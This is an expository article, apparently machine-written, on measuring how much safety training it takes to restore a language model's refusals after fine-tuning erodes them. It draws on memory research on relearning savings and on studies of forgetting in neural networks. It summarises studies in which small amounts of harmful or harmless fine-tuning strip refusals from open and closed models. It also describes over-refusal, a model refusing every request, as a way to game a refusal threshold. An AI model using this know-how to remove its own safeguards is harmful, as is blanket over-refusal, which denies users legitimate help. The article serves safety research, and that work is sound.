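# Re-alignment cost as a measure of how deeply fine-tuning erased a language model's safety training

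## How fine-tuning erodes refusals, and what suppression and removal mean

Re-alignment cost is the smallest amount of extra safety training that makes a language model refuse harmful requests again after fine-tuning has made it stop. Researchers count it in training examples or training steps, using a fixed training recipe and a fixed target level of refusals. If a handful of examples brings the refusals back, whatever produced them may still have been in the model, but if it takes as much training as the first time, the fine-tuning probably destroyed it.

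### How a model learns to refuse

A large language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large amount of text. The resulting base model continues text but does not consistently follow or refuse instructions. Developers then train it further to act as an assistant. This includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests.

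All of these stages change the model in the same way, by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers its behaviour depends on. In one gradient step, the training program measures how far the model's output on a small batch of examples is from the target, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that would shrink the error. An epoch is one full pass through the training data. A hundred examples in batches of twenty make five steps per epoch, so five epochs make twenty-five steps, which is a very small training job.

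Safety training usually combines supervised fine-tuning with preference training, according to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025). Supervised fine-tuning for safety pairs harmful requests with written refusals and raises the probability of those refusals. Preference training uses pairs of answers and makes the one people rated higher more likely than the one they rated lower. Reinforcement learning from human feedback does this through a learned reward score, while direct preference optimization (DPO) learns directly from the pairs.

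Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. Safety training is one form of it, but in this line of research the term mostly means training that a customer or hobbyist does on the finished model, for example to make it better at medical questions. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights. For each chosen weight matrix, it trains two small matrices and adds their product to the original. LoRA uses fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning, but it also limits how the model can change.

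### What later training does to refusals

Fine-tuning on either harmful or harmless data can lower a model's refusal rate. In the best-known early demonstration, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that a few harmful examples largely removed the refusals of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and that ordinary harmless datasets also weakened them, though less.

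Researchers usually measure the loss of refusals by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. An experimenter gives the model a fixed list of harmful requests, has a judge (normally another language model) mark each response as safe or unsafe, and divides the number of unsafe responses by the number of requests. The name is a little misleading, because the test doesn't require an attack. Many studies use HEx-PHI, a list of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories.

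Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used that list in *When Safety Routing Breaks* to measure how much fine-tuning on harmless data damages two open models common in this research. They ran full fine-tuning for five epochs on 100 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset, with no harmful content in the sample. The attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4% (about 249 of the 330 requests) for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A second harmless dataset, Dolly, gave similar results.

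Choosing fine-tuning examples carefully makes the collapse less severe but does not prevent it. To test whether a few odd examples caused the collapse, Guo and colleagues picked the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. Llama still reached 53% with one selection method and 67% with another, compared with 76% for 100 random examples.

These are large changes for twenty-five gradient steps, but the Llama model also lost general ability. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 68.6 to 55.0, a loss that a careful customer probably wouldn't accept. Qwen is clearer evidence that fine-tuning can erode refusals without much loss of general ability, since it lost most of its refusals but under five points on MMLU. The training method also matters a great deal. With LoRA, the same 100 examples left both models at or below their starting attack success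 rates (2.4% for Llama, 4.5% for Qwen). Llama's rate rose to 44.8% only with 5,000 examples, while Qwen's was still just 9.1%.

*Safety at One Shot* (2026) is the best source for comparing harmless and harmful data under one judge. Zhang, He and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on harmless tasks, and separately on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs. The entries are attack success rates in per cent.

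| Model | Before | School maths | Database queries | Dialogue summaries | Harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 7.6 | 18.5 | 30.9 | 95.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 29.4 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 98.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1 | 14.5 | 27.0 | 33.9 | 98.8 |

Every model lost some of its refusals after fine-tuning on harmless tasks, and nearly all of them after fine-tuning on harmful data. Closed models are affected too. GPT-4.1 went from 0% to 12.4% after Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on the database task. Other studies also found that harmful data erodes safety more than harmless data does. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B after LoRA training on school maths, though a smaller one than after harmful data. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) scored Llama-3-8B-Instruct for harmfulness from 0 to 1, and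 it averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious tampering. They had searched for the training settings that made the model most harmful while leaving its general ability mostly intact, so 0.35 is nearer to a bad case than to a typical one.

Results from different studies are hard to compare. Before any fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 scores 6.2% in one of these papers and 1.5% in another on the same list of requests. The two teams used different judges, which probably explains most of the difference. A gap of a few points between studies therefore means little, and even a gap as large as 8% versus 75%, though meaningful, combines the effects of the data, the training recipe and the judge.

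*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) audited fine-tuned models that people can download, using a set of safety benchmarks on public derivatives of two small models. Eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B scored 4.9 points lower on average than the official instruction-tuned version. That average includes the base model, which never had the full safety training; without it the drop is about 3 points. Four derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B showed no average drop, although one coding model lost 13 points and a model for calling software functions gained 18. Han and Takahashi conclude that the degradation is "not a uniform safety collapse", which seems right. Harmless fine-tuning can remove refusals very quickly, but the laboratory figures overstate how often it does so in practice.

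### Two models that give the same answer

An attack success rate measures a model's outputs, but it doesn't show whether fine-tuning suppressed or removed the mechanism that used to produce refusals.

Suppression means that the model no longer refuses, but the mechanism that produced refusals is still stored in its weights. Something else now outweighs that mechanism or cuts it off from the output. A small change to the weights should then restore refusals for all kinds of request, including those the repair didn't cover. Removal means that the mechanism is no longer stored, so the model must learn to refuse again through larger changes to the weights, and it should refuse only as broadly as the new training generalises. A real model may well fall somewhere between the two.

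A base model that never had safety training and a safety-trained model after a week of harmless fine-tuning could both give instructions for breaking into a house, even in the same words. But the fine-tuned model may still partly form a refusal internally. Guo and colleagues tested for this by decoding the model's internal state after every layer, as if each layer were the last, and comparing the scores of refusal words with those of compliant words. Before fine-tuning, the safety-trained model scored refusal words higher in the late layers. After harmless fine-tuning, the scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but those of compliant words rose earlier and went higher. This suggests that fine-tuning suppressed the refusal without erasing it.

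The same paper's second piece of evidence is that copying the final layer's state from the safe model into the eroded one restored 96.9% of the lead that refusal words had held. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the final layer's state almost entirely determines the next word, so copying it was almost certain to restore most of the lead.

A fine-tuned model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones does not show that its safety training survived, because that ability comes mainly from pretraining. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that tests whether information can be read from a model's internal activations, to separate the two kinds of request in six safety-trained models. They then fine-tuned the models on harmful data until refusals had nearly vanished, and applied the same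 probe again. Its scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.995, mostly far above 0.5, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. As a control, they tested base models with no safety training, which scored 0.907 to 0.944, almost as high as the 0.946 to 0.976 of their safety-trained relatives.

Models can mostly tell which requests are harmful before safety training. Safety training links that distinction to refusal. Suppression means that the link survives but is overridden, and removal means that the link is gone. The model may still recognize harmful requests in either case. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that harmless training of speech models suppresses refusal but leaves the detection of harm in place. That finding is therefore compatible with both suppression and removal as defined here.

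A similar doubt applies to *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2026), which argues that safety behaviours are "not erased but shifted" to less influential parts of the weights. The paper compares how badly a model predicts each of a set of harmful texts before and after harmless fine-tuning, and reports correlations between 0.85 and 0.99, much steadier than for medical, coding or other texts. This shows that some of what the model learned about harmful content survives fine-tuning. It is harder to say whether the model learned it in safety training or in pretraining, because the probabilities a model assigns to texts depend heavily on pretraining.

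### What depends on the difference

The most practical difference between suppressed and removed refusals is how much work it takes to restore them. An organisation that downloads a fine-tuned model often has neither the original training recipe nor the budget to repeat the safety training. If the refusals are only suppressed, it may not need either. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) work on this assumption in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*. They take the direction associated with refusal in the original model's activations and write it into the weights of versions fine-tuned for medicine, law and finance, without any training. This helps, which suggests to them that fine-tuning preserves a shared structure for refusal. If that structure were gone, an organisation would have to teach the model to refuse from the beginning, with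 all the data that requires.

A repair that appears to have worked may not be reliable, because a model can pass the test it was repaired against and still fail another. Before any repair, the medical derivative of Llama 2 that Chhabra and colleagues examined answered none of 100 harmful requests under normal conditions. It answered 18.4% when the experimenters manipulated how it picked its words and left out the usual chat formatting.

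Results from Guo and colleagues support the same conclusion. They supplemented the untouched Llama model with 256 safety examples, which lowered its attack success rate from 6.2% to 0%. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmless Alpaca examples, the supplemented model's rate rose to 85.7%, compared with 75.4% for the model without the supplement. With a supplement drawn from a safety dataset of about 10,000 examples, the rate also started at 0% and rose to 59.6%. On Qwen, both supplemented models ended with higher rates than the unsupplemented one. A 0% attack success rate is therefore little evidence of how well refusals will withstand further fine-tuning, so it is risky to repair a model with a few examples and stop there.

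There is reason to expect harmless and harmful data to damage refusals in different ways. Harmless data contains no harmful requests, so any effect on refusals is a side effect. Harmful data directly trains the model to comply with requests it used to refuse, which could weaken the link that safety training built between harmful requests and refusal. The gap in attack success rates is consistent with this difference but doesn't establish it, because harmful data would produce the same gap if it only suppressed refusals more strongly.

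Internal evidence also does not yet settle whether fine-tuning suppresses refusals or removes them. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning cut the probability of opening with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07 across five models, and that the leading words in the late layers changed from refusals to affirmative and code-related words. This looks like deeper damage than harmless fine-tuning caused, since refusal words still gained strength after that. But the analysis lists only the top word at each layer, so a refusal ranked second would not appear.

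Researchers can test for this using behaviour alone, by training the eroded model on refusals again and measuring how much training it needs to recover them. Needing only a little indicates that fine-tuning suppressed the refusals, while needing a lot indicates that it removed them. Bach and colleagues reason that if fine-tuning had destroyed the structure behind refusals, restoring them would require rebuilding it from scratch or making large changes to the weights, whereas a preserved structure would need only small, precise updates. Guo and colleagues argue similarly, based on their finding that very few safety examples undid the erosion in their models. The idea is much older than language models, and memory researchers call the effort spared in relearning "savings".

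The inference is plausible, but it can fail in both directions. A badly chosen training recipe can make refusal look hard to relearn when it is easy. A more serious problem is that refusal may be easy for any model to learn, including one with no earlier safety training to recover. Qi, Panda and colleagues took the base version of Llama-2-7B, which gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the HEx-PHI requests, and forced its responses to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The rate fell to 2.1%. Pretraining alone had taught the model how a sentence with that opening tends to continue, so safety training would only have to supply the first few words. If a model that never learned to refuse can also learn it from a few examples, then a low re-alignment cost is not evidence that any of the original safety training survived fine-tuning.

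## Measuring what remains by the cost of relearning it

A count of relearning steps needs something to compare it with, and the oldest measure of this kind had a comparison built in. Hermann Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885), wanted to know how much of a memory is left once a person can no longer bring it to mind. Ebbinghaus was his own test subject. He memorised lists of 13 nonsense syllables until he could recite them twice without a mistake, waited, and then memorised the same lists again to the same standard. If the second round took less time, something from the first must have survived. The measure is called savings:

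S = (original effort − relearning effort) / original effort

Savings are 0% when relearning takes as long as the original learning did and 100% when nothing needs relearning. Ebbinghaus found savings of 58% after about twenty minutes, 33.7% after a day and roughly a fifth after a month.

Savings of 33.7% mean that about a third of the memory is left only if memory strength grows by a fixed amount v for every second of study, an assumption that Murre and Chessa (2023) explain in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*. Learning a list to the required standard takes L seconds and builds a strength of vL. After a delay, only a fraction f of that strength remains, so relearning has to supply the missing vL(1 − f), which takes L(1 − f) seconds. The savings are then (L − L(1 − f)) / L, which is exactly f. This result doesn't depend on the required standard, so the savings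 should be the same whether the standard is 80% or 100% correct.

Ebbinghaus's data fit this assumption very well. The time he needed to learn a set of lists fell almost linearly with the number of times he had repeated them the day before, from 1,270 seconds with no repetitions to 454 seconds after 64. Neural networks usually don't learn linearly. They often improve fast and then slow down, or barely improve and then jump. The savings then depend on what level of performance the experimenter counts as relearned, and a difference between 40% and 60% is hard to interpret.

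### Savings in a network that seemed to have forgotten everything

In the late 1980s, neural networks appeared to forget far more abruptly than people do. McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network sums that involved adding 1, then sums that involved adding 2, and its accuracy on the earlier sums collapsed. They called this catastrophic interference. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, rebuilt the network and reproduced the result. After 40 epochs of training on sixteen sums that involved adding 1, the network answered all of them correctly. After one epoch on the sums that involved adding 2, it still answered an average of 8.6 of the original sixteen correctly, and after five epochs, 2.8.

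Hetherington and Seidenberg then tested for savings. After 40 epochs on the 2's, they trained the network on a mixture of the old 1's problems and a new set of 3's. Over the first 25 epochs, it made significantly fewer errors on the 1's than on the 3's. If the 2's had wiped out the 1's, it should have learned both at the same rate. To check that the 1's were not just easier, they also trained a fresh network on the mixture, and it showed no significant difference between the two halves.

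The paper also reports that three epochs of retraining raised accuracy on the 1's from 12.5% to 86.3%, and five epochs raised it to 97.5%. But over the first five epochs the network did about as well on the 3's, which it had never seen. Much of the quick recovery was therefore probably a general readiness to learn sums of this kind, and only the gap between the 1's and the 3's is evidence that the network had kept something of the 1's in particular. Similarly, a language model that regains its refusals after a few examples may be showing a general readiness to learn refusals, rather than the remains of its earlier safety training.

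These savings qualified the claim that the forgetting was catastrophic, because the network's weights still held information that its answers no longer showed. They also suggested that, if relearning takes little training, a few reminders should prevent the collapse, and children learning arithmetic do get reminders. Hetherington and Seidenberg tried a schedule that phased old problems out gradually, and the network still got 91% of the 1's right 35 epochs after it had last trained on them. They cautioned that a toy network is limited evidence about networks in general. Savings still became a standard measure. In *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, a short report on a 1993 workshop, French notes that all the speakers measured forgetting this way. One of them, Hetherington, had found that pretraining a network on related material almost eliminated the interference.

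### Different measures give different rankings

Accuracy after forgetting and speed of relearning need not agree about which network forgot more. Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021), in *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, compared four measures:

- Retention is accuracy on an old task after the network has learned a new one. A refusal rate measured after fine-tuning is a retention measure.
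- Relearning is how much faster the network masters the old task the second time.
- Activation overlap is how much the same internal units respond to different inputs.
- Pairwise interference is how much a training step on one example changes the error on another.

They used these measures to compare four optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight against its gradient. Momentum also carries over part of the previous movement, RMSProp scales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients, and Adam combines momentum and RMSProp.

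In the main test, a network with one hidden layer learned to recognise handwritten ones and twos, then threes and fours, and then went through both pairs again. It moved to the next pair once its running accuracy had stayed at 90% for five steps in a row. Ashley and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each optimiser and ran each optimiser 500 times. The savings in this table are calculated from the average step counts.

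| Optimiser | Steps to learn ones and twos | Steps to relearn them | Savings | Rank by retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 105.7 | 52.1 | 51% | 2 |
| RMSProp | 60.2 | 49.3 | 18% | 1 |
| Momentum | 135.9 | 155.0 | −14% | joint 3 |
| Adam | 83.0 | 136.1 | −64% | joint 3 |

RMSProp forgot least as measured by retention, and SGD forgot least as measured by relearning. Activation overlap ranked SGD and momentum joint first and RMSProp third. Pairwise interference roughly agreed with retention and relearning on the digits, but on a simulated task of driving a car up a hill it ranked Adam and momentum joint first and SGD last. SGD did best overall and Adam did worst, but Ashley and colleagues conclude that no single measure captures forgetting, and they recommend reporting at least retention and relearning.

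The table also shows that a low relearning cost does not always mean high savings. RMSProp relearned the digits in the fewest steps, but its savings were much lower than SGD's because it had also learned them quickly the first time.

Savings can also be negative. When Ashley and colleagues repeated the test with pictures of clothes, the network took longer to relearn the first pair than to learn it with every optimiser, from 30% longer with SGD to 156% longer with Adam. Training on the second pair had probably taught the network never to answer with the first pair, and retraining had to undo that first. So slow relearning is poor evidence that nothing was left. It can also result from the training settings. On the digits, raising momentum from 0.81 to 0.99 took the savings from 13% to −223%.

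### Defining re-alignment cost for refusals

The closest precedent for measuring refusals this way comes from machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget chosen data. *Machine Unlearning*, a 2024 survey, defines relearn time as the number of epochs an unlearned model needs to regain its original accuracy on the deleted data. The survey points out that a model may regain most of its accuracy quickly but take very long to regain the rest, or never do so. A later variant, the Anamnesis Index, therefore requires only that accuracy come within a set margin of the original.

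The same approach works for refusals:

1. Choose a list of harmful test requests, a judge and a threshold. None of the test requests may appear in the training examples, and it is better still if some kinds of harm appear only in the test. The threshold should sit a little below the refusal rate the model had before erosion.
2. Choose the safety examples and fix their order, so that a set of 20 contains the set of 10.
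3. Fix the recipe: which weights can change, the optimiser, the learning rate, the batch size and the length of training.
4. Train the eroded model and test it at regular intervals. To count examples instead of steps, train a fresh copy of the eroded model on each size of example set.
5. Record the first step, or the smallest number of examples, at which the refusal rate reaches the threshold.

Let R be the refusal rate on the test requests (one minus the attack success rate), and let τ be the threshold. For an eroded model M, the two versions of the cost are:

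C_steps(M) = the smallest k for which R(M after k steps) ≥ τ

C_examples(M) = the smallest n for which R(M after the full recipe on n examples) ≥ τ

Relying on the first time a model reaches the threshold, as in the last instruction, can mislead. With 100 test requests and a true refusal rate of 90%, chance alone typically moves the measured rate by about three points, so a model tested often enough will cross the threshold early by luck. Ashley and colleagues mostly solve this by requiring several passes in a row. A model that never reaches the threshold has a cost greater than the longest run tried.

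To turn a cost into savings, the experimenter needs an original effort to divide by. Ebbinghaus could use his own first learning. For a language model, the original safety training won't do, because it used other data and other methods, often undisclosed, and was much larger than any repair. The sensible substitute is a never-taught reference N, a matched model without safety training that goes through the same recipe:

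S(M) = (C(N) − C(M)) / C(N)

The comparison depends heavily on how closely N matches M. A base model that can't yet hold a conversation is a poor match for a chat model, because some of its training steps would go into learning the format. Zhou (2026) used a close match in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*. Zhou taught a small language model invented facts, such as that the element of "Myrorak" is "zoridium". A control version saw both names equally often but never together. After further training on other material had partly erased the facts, the model relearned them about 0.69 updates sooner than the control learned them, a saving of about 18% of the roughly four updates that entirely new facts required. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) found a similar saving in speech-recognition models that had lost their first language,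 which relearned it 14% faster than models that had never been trained on it.

A random network is a much easier reference to beat. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained a small transformer on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned it on text that used only half of the rules. For a long stretch of the fine-tuning, the model could relearn most of the missing rules much faster than a randomly initialised network could learn them. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison with the 14% and 18%. But a random network has to learn everything, including whatever the old and new material have in common, so large savings against it may reflect very little memory of the particular thing that was lost. Researchers can also check the whole scale against anchor models, whose internal state they know in advance.

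### Examples, steps, epochs and distance

Re-alignment cost can be measured in examples, steps or epochs, and two repairs that are equal in one unit can differ by a large factor in another. Training for 50 epochs on ten examples in a single batch takes 50 steps, and so does training once on 500 examples in batches of ten, which needs fifty times as much data. Smaller batches also raise the step count without adding any data. Examples are the natural unit for someone who has to write or buy the safety data, while steps are closer to the amount of computation if the batches are the same size. Epochs mean little unless the size of the dataset is also given.

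The number of examples or steps does not directly measure how far the weights had to move, and the distinction between suppression and removal is partly about that distance. With Adam, each step changes a weight by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the size of the gradient. After k steps, the weight has moved about kη if the steps all went in the same direction, but only about η√k if their directions were random. A hundred steps can therefore move a weight by about 100η or only about 10η.

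Luo and colleagues observed both patterns in one fine-tuning run. The model stopped producing the missing rules after a number of steps proportional to 1/η, which fits a steady push. It lost its internal representation of those rules much later, after a number proportional to 1/η², which fits random drift. Tripling the learning rate would therefore make the model stop producing the rules in a third as many steps and lose the representation in a ninth as many. Distance is also a flawed unit, because a large change to weights that hardly affect refusals counts as much as an equally large change to weights that control them.

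A step count also includes the steps needed to undo the suppression. When Luo and colleagues retrained their model on the full grammar, it needed more steps the longer it had previously been fine-tuned. This increase began while a linear probe could still recover the relevant information almost perfectly. Their explanation is that continued fine-tuning kept making the missing rules less probable, which left more to reverse. The simplest rules took longer to relearn than a random network took to learn them. These relearning times come from a single run, but they are consistent with the negative savings in the clothing test.

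A single count also hides how recovery changes over time. Zhou tested facts after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates, among other points. The advantage of the previously taught facts peaked at about two updates and had almost vanished by 16, so a test only at 16 would have found almost no savings. Zhou's main measure is therefore the average improvement over those five points, after subtracting each model's starting level. Plotting the refusal rate against the number of steps gives more detail and lets readers apply any threshold.

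### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Three models share the same pretraining and instruction tuning. Models B and H then had safety training, followed by benign erosion in B and harmful erosion in H. Model N, the never-taught reference, had no safety training. An experimenter trains all three with the same recipe and records the percentage of held-out harmful requests each refuses.

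| Steps | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (benign erosion) | 30 | 60 | 82 | 88 | 91 | 93 | 95 |
| H (harmful erosion) | 5 | 15 | 35 | 60 | 82 | 95 | 97 |
| N (never taught) | 10 | 15 | 25 | 45 | 65 | 82 | 96 |

With a threshold of 80%, B needs 10 steps, H needs 40 and N needs 80. The savings are (80 − 10) / 80 = 87.5% for B and (80 − 40) / 80 = 50% for H. This suggests that the benign fine-tuning mostly suppressed the refusals, while the harmful fine-tuning did more lasting damage.

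With a threshold of 95%, B needs 160 steps, H needs 80 and N needs 160. H's savings are still 50%, but B's have fallen to zero, so B now looks like a model that never had any safety training, even though only the threshold has changed. B recovers most of its refusals almost at once but is slow to recover the last few, perhaps because its fine-tuning data did particular damage to its refusals of one kind of request.

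The learning rate can reverse the order too. Suppose the threshold is 80% again but the learning rate is ten times higher. N now needs 12 steps and H needs 6. B needs 8, because it was already close to refusing and the large steps overshoot. The savings are 33% for B and 50% for H.

Averaging over the curve, as Zhou does, gives yet another result. At the original learning rate, B's mean refusal rate over the five tests from step 5 to step 80 is 82.8%, which is 52.8 points above its starting level. H gains 52.4 points and N gains 36.4. By this measure B and H have almost the same advantage over the never-taught model, and B's apparent lead came largely from its head start. (This is a little unfair to B, which had less room to improve. Zhou reduces that problem by using log-odds, a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%.)

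None of these choices is wrong, so an experimenter should fix the threshold before seeing any results and repeat the measurement at several learning rates. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026), which studies unlearning, reports its relearning measure separately for several learning rates. If B stays ahead of H across all reasonable settings, the ranking probably reflects a difference between the models. If the order changes, as it does in this example, the experimenter should report the set of curves instead of a single ranking.

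### Why over-refusal has to be part of the test

A model that replies "I can't help with that" to every message refuses 100% of harmful requests, so it passes any refusal threshold. This behavior is easy to train because the model doesn't have to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and a small training set that contains only refusals pushes the model toward it. Re-alignment cost would then measure how quickly a model can learn one fixed sentence. A model that never had safety training can probably learn that sentence about as fast, so comparing the two would reveal nothing about the old safety training.

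The remedy is a second list of test requests, all harmless, including some that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen process on a computer. Let O be the share of these that the model refuses, and let ω be the highest share the experimenter will accept, for instance the rate the model had before it was eroded. The cost becomes:

C_steps(M) = the smallest k for which R ≥ τ and O ≤ ω

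The safety examples should then include harmless requests with helpful answers, because otherwise little in the training would keep O low. Chhabra and colleagues likewise aim for their training-free repair to increase refusals of harmful prompts while preserving performance on harmless ones. Checking response length also helps, since very short answers can be mistaken for safe ones.

The extra condition can change the savings as much as the threshold does. Suppose that at step 10 model B refuses 82% of harmful requests but also 40% of harmless ones, and that its over-refusal drops to an acceptable 5% only at step 40. B then needs 40 steps instead of 10. If H and N already meet the over-refusal limit when they reach the 80% threshold, B's savings fall from 87.5% to 50%, the same as H's.

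## Why much apparent forgetting can be reversed

Savings show that something survived the forgetting, but not what survived or why the network had stopped using it. To find out, researchers have studied small models whose entire training they controlled, so they knew exactly what each model had learned and when.

### Fine-tuning as a thin wrapper

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) considered three things that fine-tuning might do to an ability from pretraining. Fine-tuning might delete the ability, make more use of a different one, or leave the ability in place and add a small transformation of its result, which they called a wrapper. If the original ability computes f(x) from an input x, a model with a wrapper g computes g(f(x)). By their definition, a model still has the ability if a linear readout from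 one of its layers gives f(x), even when its final answer is something else.

The main example is counting letters. Suppose a model can count the a's in a string, and someone fine-tunes it to count b's, using only strings that contain exactly one more b than a. The model could learn to count b's, or it could keep counting a's and learn a wrapper that adds one. The wrapper gives the right answer on every training string and takes very little new learning.

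Jain and colleagues pretrained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on counting and similar tasks, then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps to count b's. Next, they trained the models to count a's again, which they called reverse fine-tuning. For comparison, they took a model that had learned to count b's but never a's and trained it on a's too. This model is a well-matched never-taught reference because it could already count.

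The never-taught model needed about 4,500 steps to reach perfect accuracy, and reached it only at the higher of two learning rates. Models that had once counted a's performed well again after 100 to 1,000 steps if questions about b's had been fairly common in pretraining. If such questions had been very rare (one counting question in a thousand), the models needed about 3,000 steps. That is roughly 78% to 98% fewer steps than the never-taught model in the common case, and 33% fewer in the rare one. The higher percentages slightly overstate the difference, because "performing well" is a looser standard than perfect accuracy.

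Jain and colleagues also looked for the wrapper inside the models. When b's were rare in pretraining and fine-tuning used a low learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's and damaged the new ability to count b's. A linear probe could usually still recover the number of a's from the middle of the network. The probe did clearly worse only when b's had been rare in pretraining and fine-tuning had used the higher learning rate, so fine-tuning sometimes caused deeper damage.

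Deleting a few neurons could restore the old ability in the rare-b models, yet these models took the longest to retrain. The number of retraining steps therefore doesn't simply reflect how much fine-tuning destroyed. Gradient descent may need thousands of steps to recover an ability that is blocked by a few easily removed neurons.

A more realistic test used small language models that write children's stories. Jain and colleagues trained them to include features such as a plot twist on request, fine-tuned them not to write twists, and then trained them to write twists again. The fairest comparison is between two models that both wrote twists in 12% of their stories at the start of this last stage. The model that had once written twists reached 56% after 30 steps and 69% after 300, while the model that had never seen twists in pretraining reached 31% and 44%. By 3,000 steps the never-taught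 model had caught up, reaching 81% while the other reached 75%. Almost all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from a very small sample of stories. However, the training loss also supports faster relearning, since the fine-tuned models' loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the never-taught models didn't reach.

### The biography experiment

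Because retraining a model to count a's itself teaches the skill, only comparison with a model that was never taught it can show how much of the recovery is new learning. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* by studying facts instead of skills. They doubted that a little fine-tuning could cancel extensive safety training, especially since ten refusal examples were enough to bring the refusals back. They proposed that performance depends both on the knowledge a model holds and on its task alignment, meaning its ability to apply that knowledge to a given task. (This use of "alignment" has nothing to do with human values.) Spurious forgetting is a drop in performance that occurs when a model loses task alignment but keeps the knowledge.

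To separate the two, they trained a transformer from random weights in three stages:

1. In pretraining, the model read short biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had a birthday, a birthplace, a university, a subject, an employer and a city of work.
2. In Task 0, it learned to answer questions about people from this group, such as "What is the birth date of Curtis Chase Emley?" It already had the facts, so it only had to learn to produce them as answers.
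3. In Task 1, it learned to answer the same kinds of questions about 20,000 new people. It had never read their biographies, so it had to learn the facts as well.

Accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of Task 1. Zheng and colleagues trained saved copies of the model from every stage for one epoch on half of the Task 0 questions, then tested each copy on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps of Task 1 scored nearly 100%. Even a copy from the end of Task 1, after 62,500 steps, scored 96%.

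The result is convincing because the two halves of Task 0 cover different facts. Reading that one person was born on May 28, 1952 gives a model no information about anyone else's birthday. Retraining could teach it the form of an answer, and perhaps help it guess how an answer begins, since 115 of the 300 universities have names starting with "University of". But the recovery test counted an answer as correct only if every token was right, which a model without the facts could achieve only by luck, so the facts must have been in the weights all along. The paper's graph plots the fall in a more lenient measure, based on the first token alone, but this doesn't explain the gap, because the model without retraining scored 11% on whole answers at the end of Task 1.

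This is strong evidence that the knowledge was recoverable, but not that recovering it took little training. The main text implies that Task 0 covered all 100,000 people, while an appendix says 50,000. With six questions per person and batches of 48, one epoch on half of the questions takes about 6,250 steps for 100,000 people or 3,125 for 50,000, whereas the collapse took 150 steps. Recovery may well have needed far fewer steps than Zheng and colleagues used, but they gave every copy the same fixed amount of training, so the experiment shows only whether a model recovered, not how soon.

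Their formal definition has the same limit. Let M_A be the model after it has learned task A, and M_B the same model after further training on task B. Let M_A′ be the result of training M_B on a third dataset, A′, which shares no knowledge with A or B. Write L_A(M) for a model's average error on task A. Forgetting is spurious if both of these hold:

L_A(M_B) ≫ L_A(M_A) (performance has dropped)

L_A(M_A′) = L_A(M_A) (training on A′ restores it)

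In the experiment, A′ is one half of Task 0 and A is the other. The equality is an idealisation, because the experimental result was 96%, not 100%. The definition sets no limit on the size of A′ or the length of the training, so a model that needs ten examples and one that needs a million could both satisfy it.

Zheng and colleagues found the same effect with a different question format and with a different optimiser. When they cut the learning rate tenfold, the collapse still happened, but at about step 1,000 instead of about step 200, so overly large updates at the start of training were not the cause. With only 20 or 200 new people, however, the model forgot very little.

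### Where the weights moved

Zheng and colleagues also examined which weights had changed. For each stage of training, they used a standard decomposition to find the main directions in which each weight matrix had moved, keeping enough directions to account for 99% of the change. They then measured the average angle between the directions from one stage and the space covered by those from another. The angle is near 0° when both stages changed the matrix in the same space, and near 90° when the changes had almost nothing in common.

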